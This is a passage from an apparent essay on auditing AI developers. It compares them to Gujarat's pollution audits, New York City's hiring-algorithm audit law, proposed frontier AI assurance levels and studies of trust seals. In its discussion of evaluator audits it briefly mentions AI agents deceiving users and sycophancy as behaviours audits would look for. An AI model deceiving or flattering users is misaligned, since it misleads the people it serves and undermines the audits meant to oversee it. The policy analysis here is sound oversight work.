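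Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to commission an audit each year and send the results to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

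Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

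The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show which change had the most effect. The plants also had a regulator to fear, whereas the readers of a METR report can't order Anthropic to do anything. Honest reports about AI may therefore change companies' behaviour less than honest reports about smoke did.

In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign evaluators from an approved pool, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. Suppose an evaluator clears 2,000 transcripts and the second team rereads 200 of them at random. If it finds ten that the evaluator should have flagged, the evaluator probably missed about 100 in all. The main difficulty is that smokestack emissions can be measured, while two competent people may disagree about whether an agent deceived its user. The public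 body would also need enough qualified evaluators, and for now there are few.

### Who decides whether an audit is due

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

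The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by concluding that its recruiters still make the decisions. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

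The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't count. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, where an outsider can't tell a law-abiding employer from one that is hiding something. An employer whose audit goes badly also has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it, so the published audits may well come from employers with better results.

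New York City did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

Even with perfect compliance, audits under this law would miss most self-serving behaviour because they look for discrimination. For example, a recruitment platform might favour applicants who pay it for a premium profile. If men and women of every race buy the profile at similar rates, the impact ratios will look fine.

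### Proposals for stronger audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. The audits would cover a company's practices as well as its models. The risks they list include unintended behaviour by AI systems and social effects such as unhealthy dependence on chatbots, so sycophancy could fall within an audit's scope even if it never caused a catastrophe.

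The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company provides. At the next, they have deeper access and look more widely at the organisation. The upper two levels rely less and less on trusting the company, and the highest requires continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

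The levels would make audits easier to compare. METR's October review, which relied on Anthropic's own document, justified much less confidence than a review with months of access to training records would, but a company can currently describe either as an independent assessment. No level can correct for an auditor who is afraid to report what it finds, so the scheme also needs rules on conflicts of interest. The Gujarat results suggest that those rules should cover who selects and pays the auditor.

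The White House has set a nearer deadline. Under the accord that President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, a date the administration announced on December 3. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are settled.

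The accord names the companies, so it avoids New York's problem, at least for these six, but it still has Gujarat's because each company hires its own auditor. The commitments are voluntary and don't cover the hospitals, banks and agencies that use AI.

### Do audits and certificates raise trust?

Certification labels seem to raise trust in AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. A label increased their trust and their willingness to use the system. In interviews, people thought a label could ease worries about privacy but would do less to ease their doubts about the AI's performance. Participants judged descriptions of AI systems, so the study can't show whether a label would reassure someone a system had already treated badly.

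People may not check what a certificate means. Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey (2012), in *Why Trust Seals Don't Work*, asked 60 experienced online shoppers to rate six websites, some of which carried seals from companies such as TRUSTe. Eye tracking showed that 38% never noticed a seal. Those who noticed one rated the site higher, but many misunderstood what the seal certified, and some thought that any site with a seal must be legitimate.

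*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified websites with independent data on their safety. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust, so a certifier that checks little will attract dubious sites. A competitor with somewhat stricter requirements did better. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. Shoppers could not tell from the seal which sites TRUSTe had reviewed.

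A weak audit can therefore raise trust, at least until somebody exposes it. AI auditors could differ because their reputations are already politically disputed. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) tells its conservative readers that METR's ties to the effective altruism movement make it unfit to judge Anthropic. The article offers little evidence that these ties have affected METR's findings, but readers who accept its argument may distrust even a thorough audit.

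Nobody appears to have tested whether people trust an AI audit less when the company chose the auditor or could redact the findings. Researchers could show participants the same clean result and vary only those two conditions and whether the auditor saw records of real use. If every version raised trust equally, a company would gain as much public confidence from a superficial audit as from a thorough one, and would have no reputational reason to show auditors its training records or internal messages.
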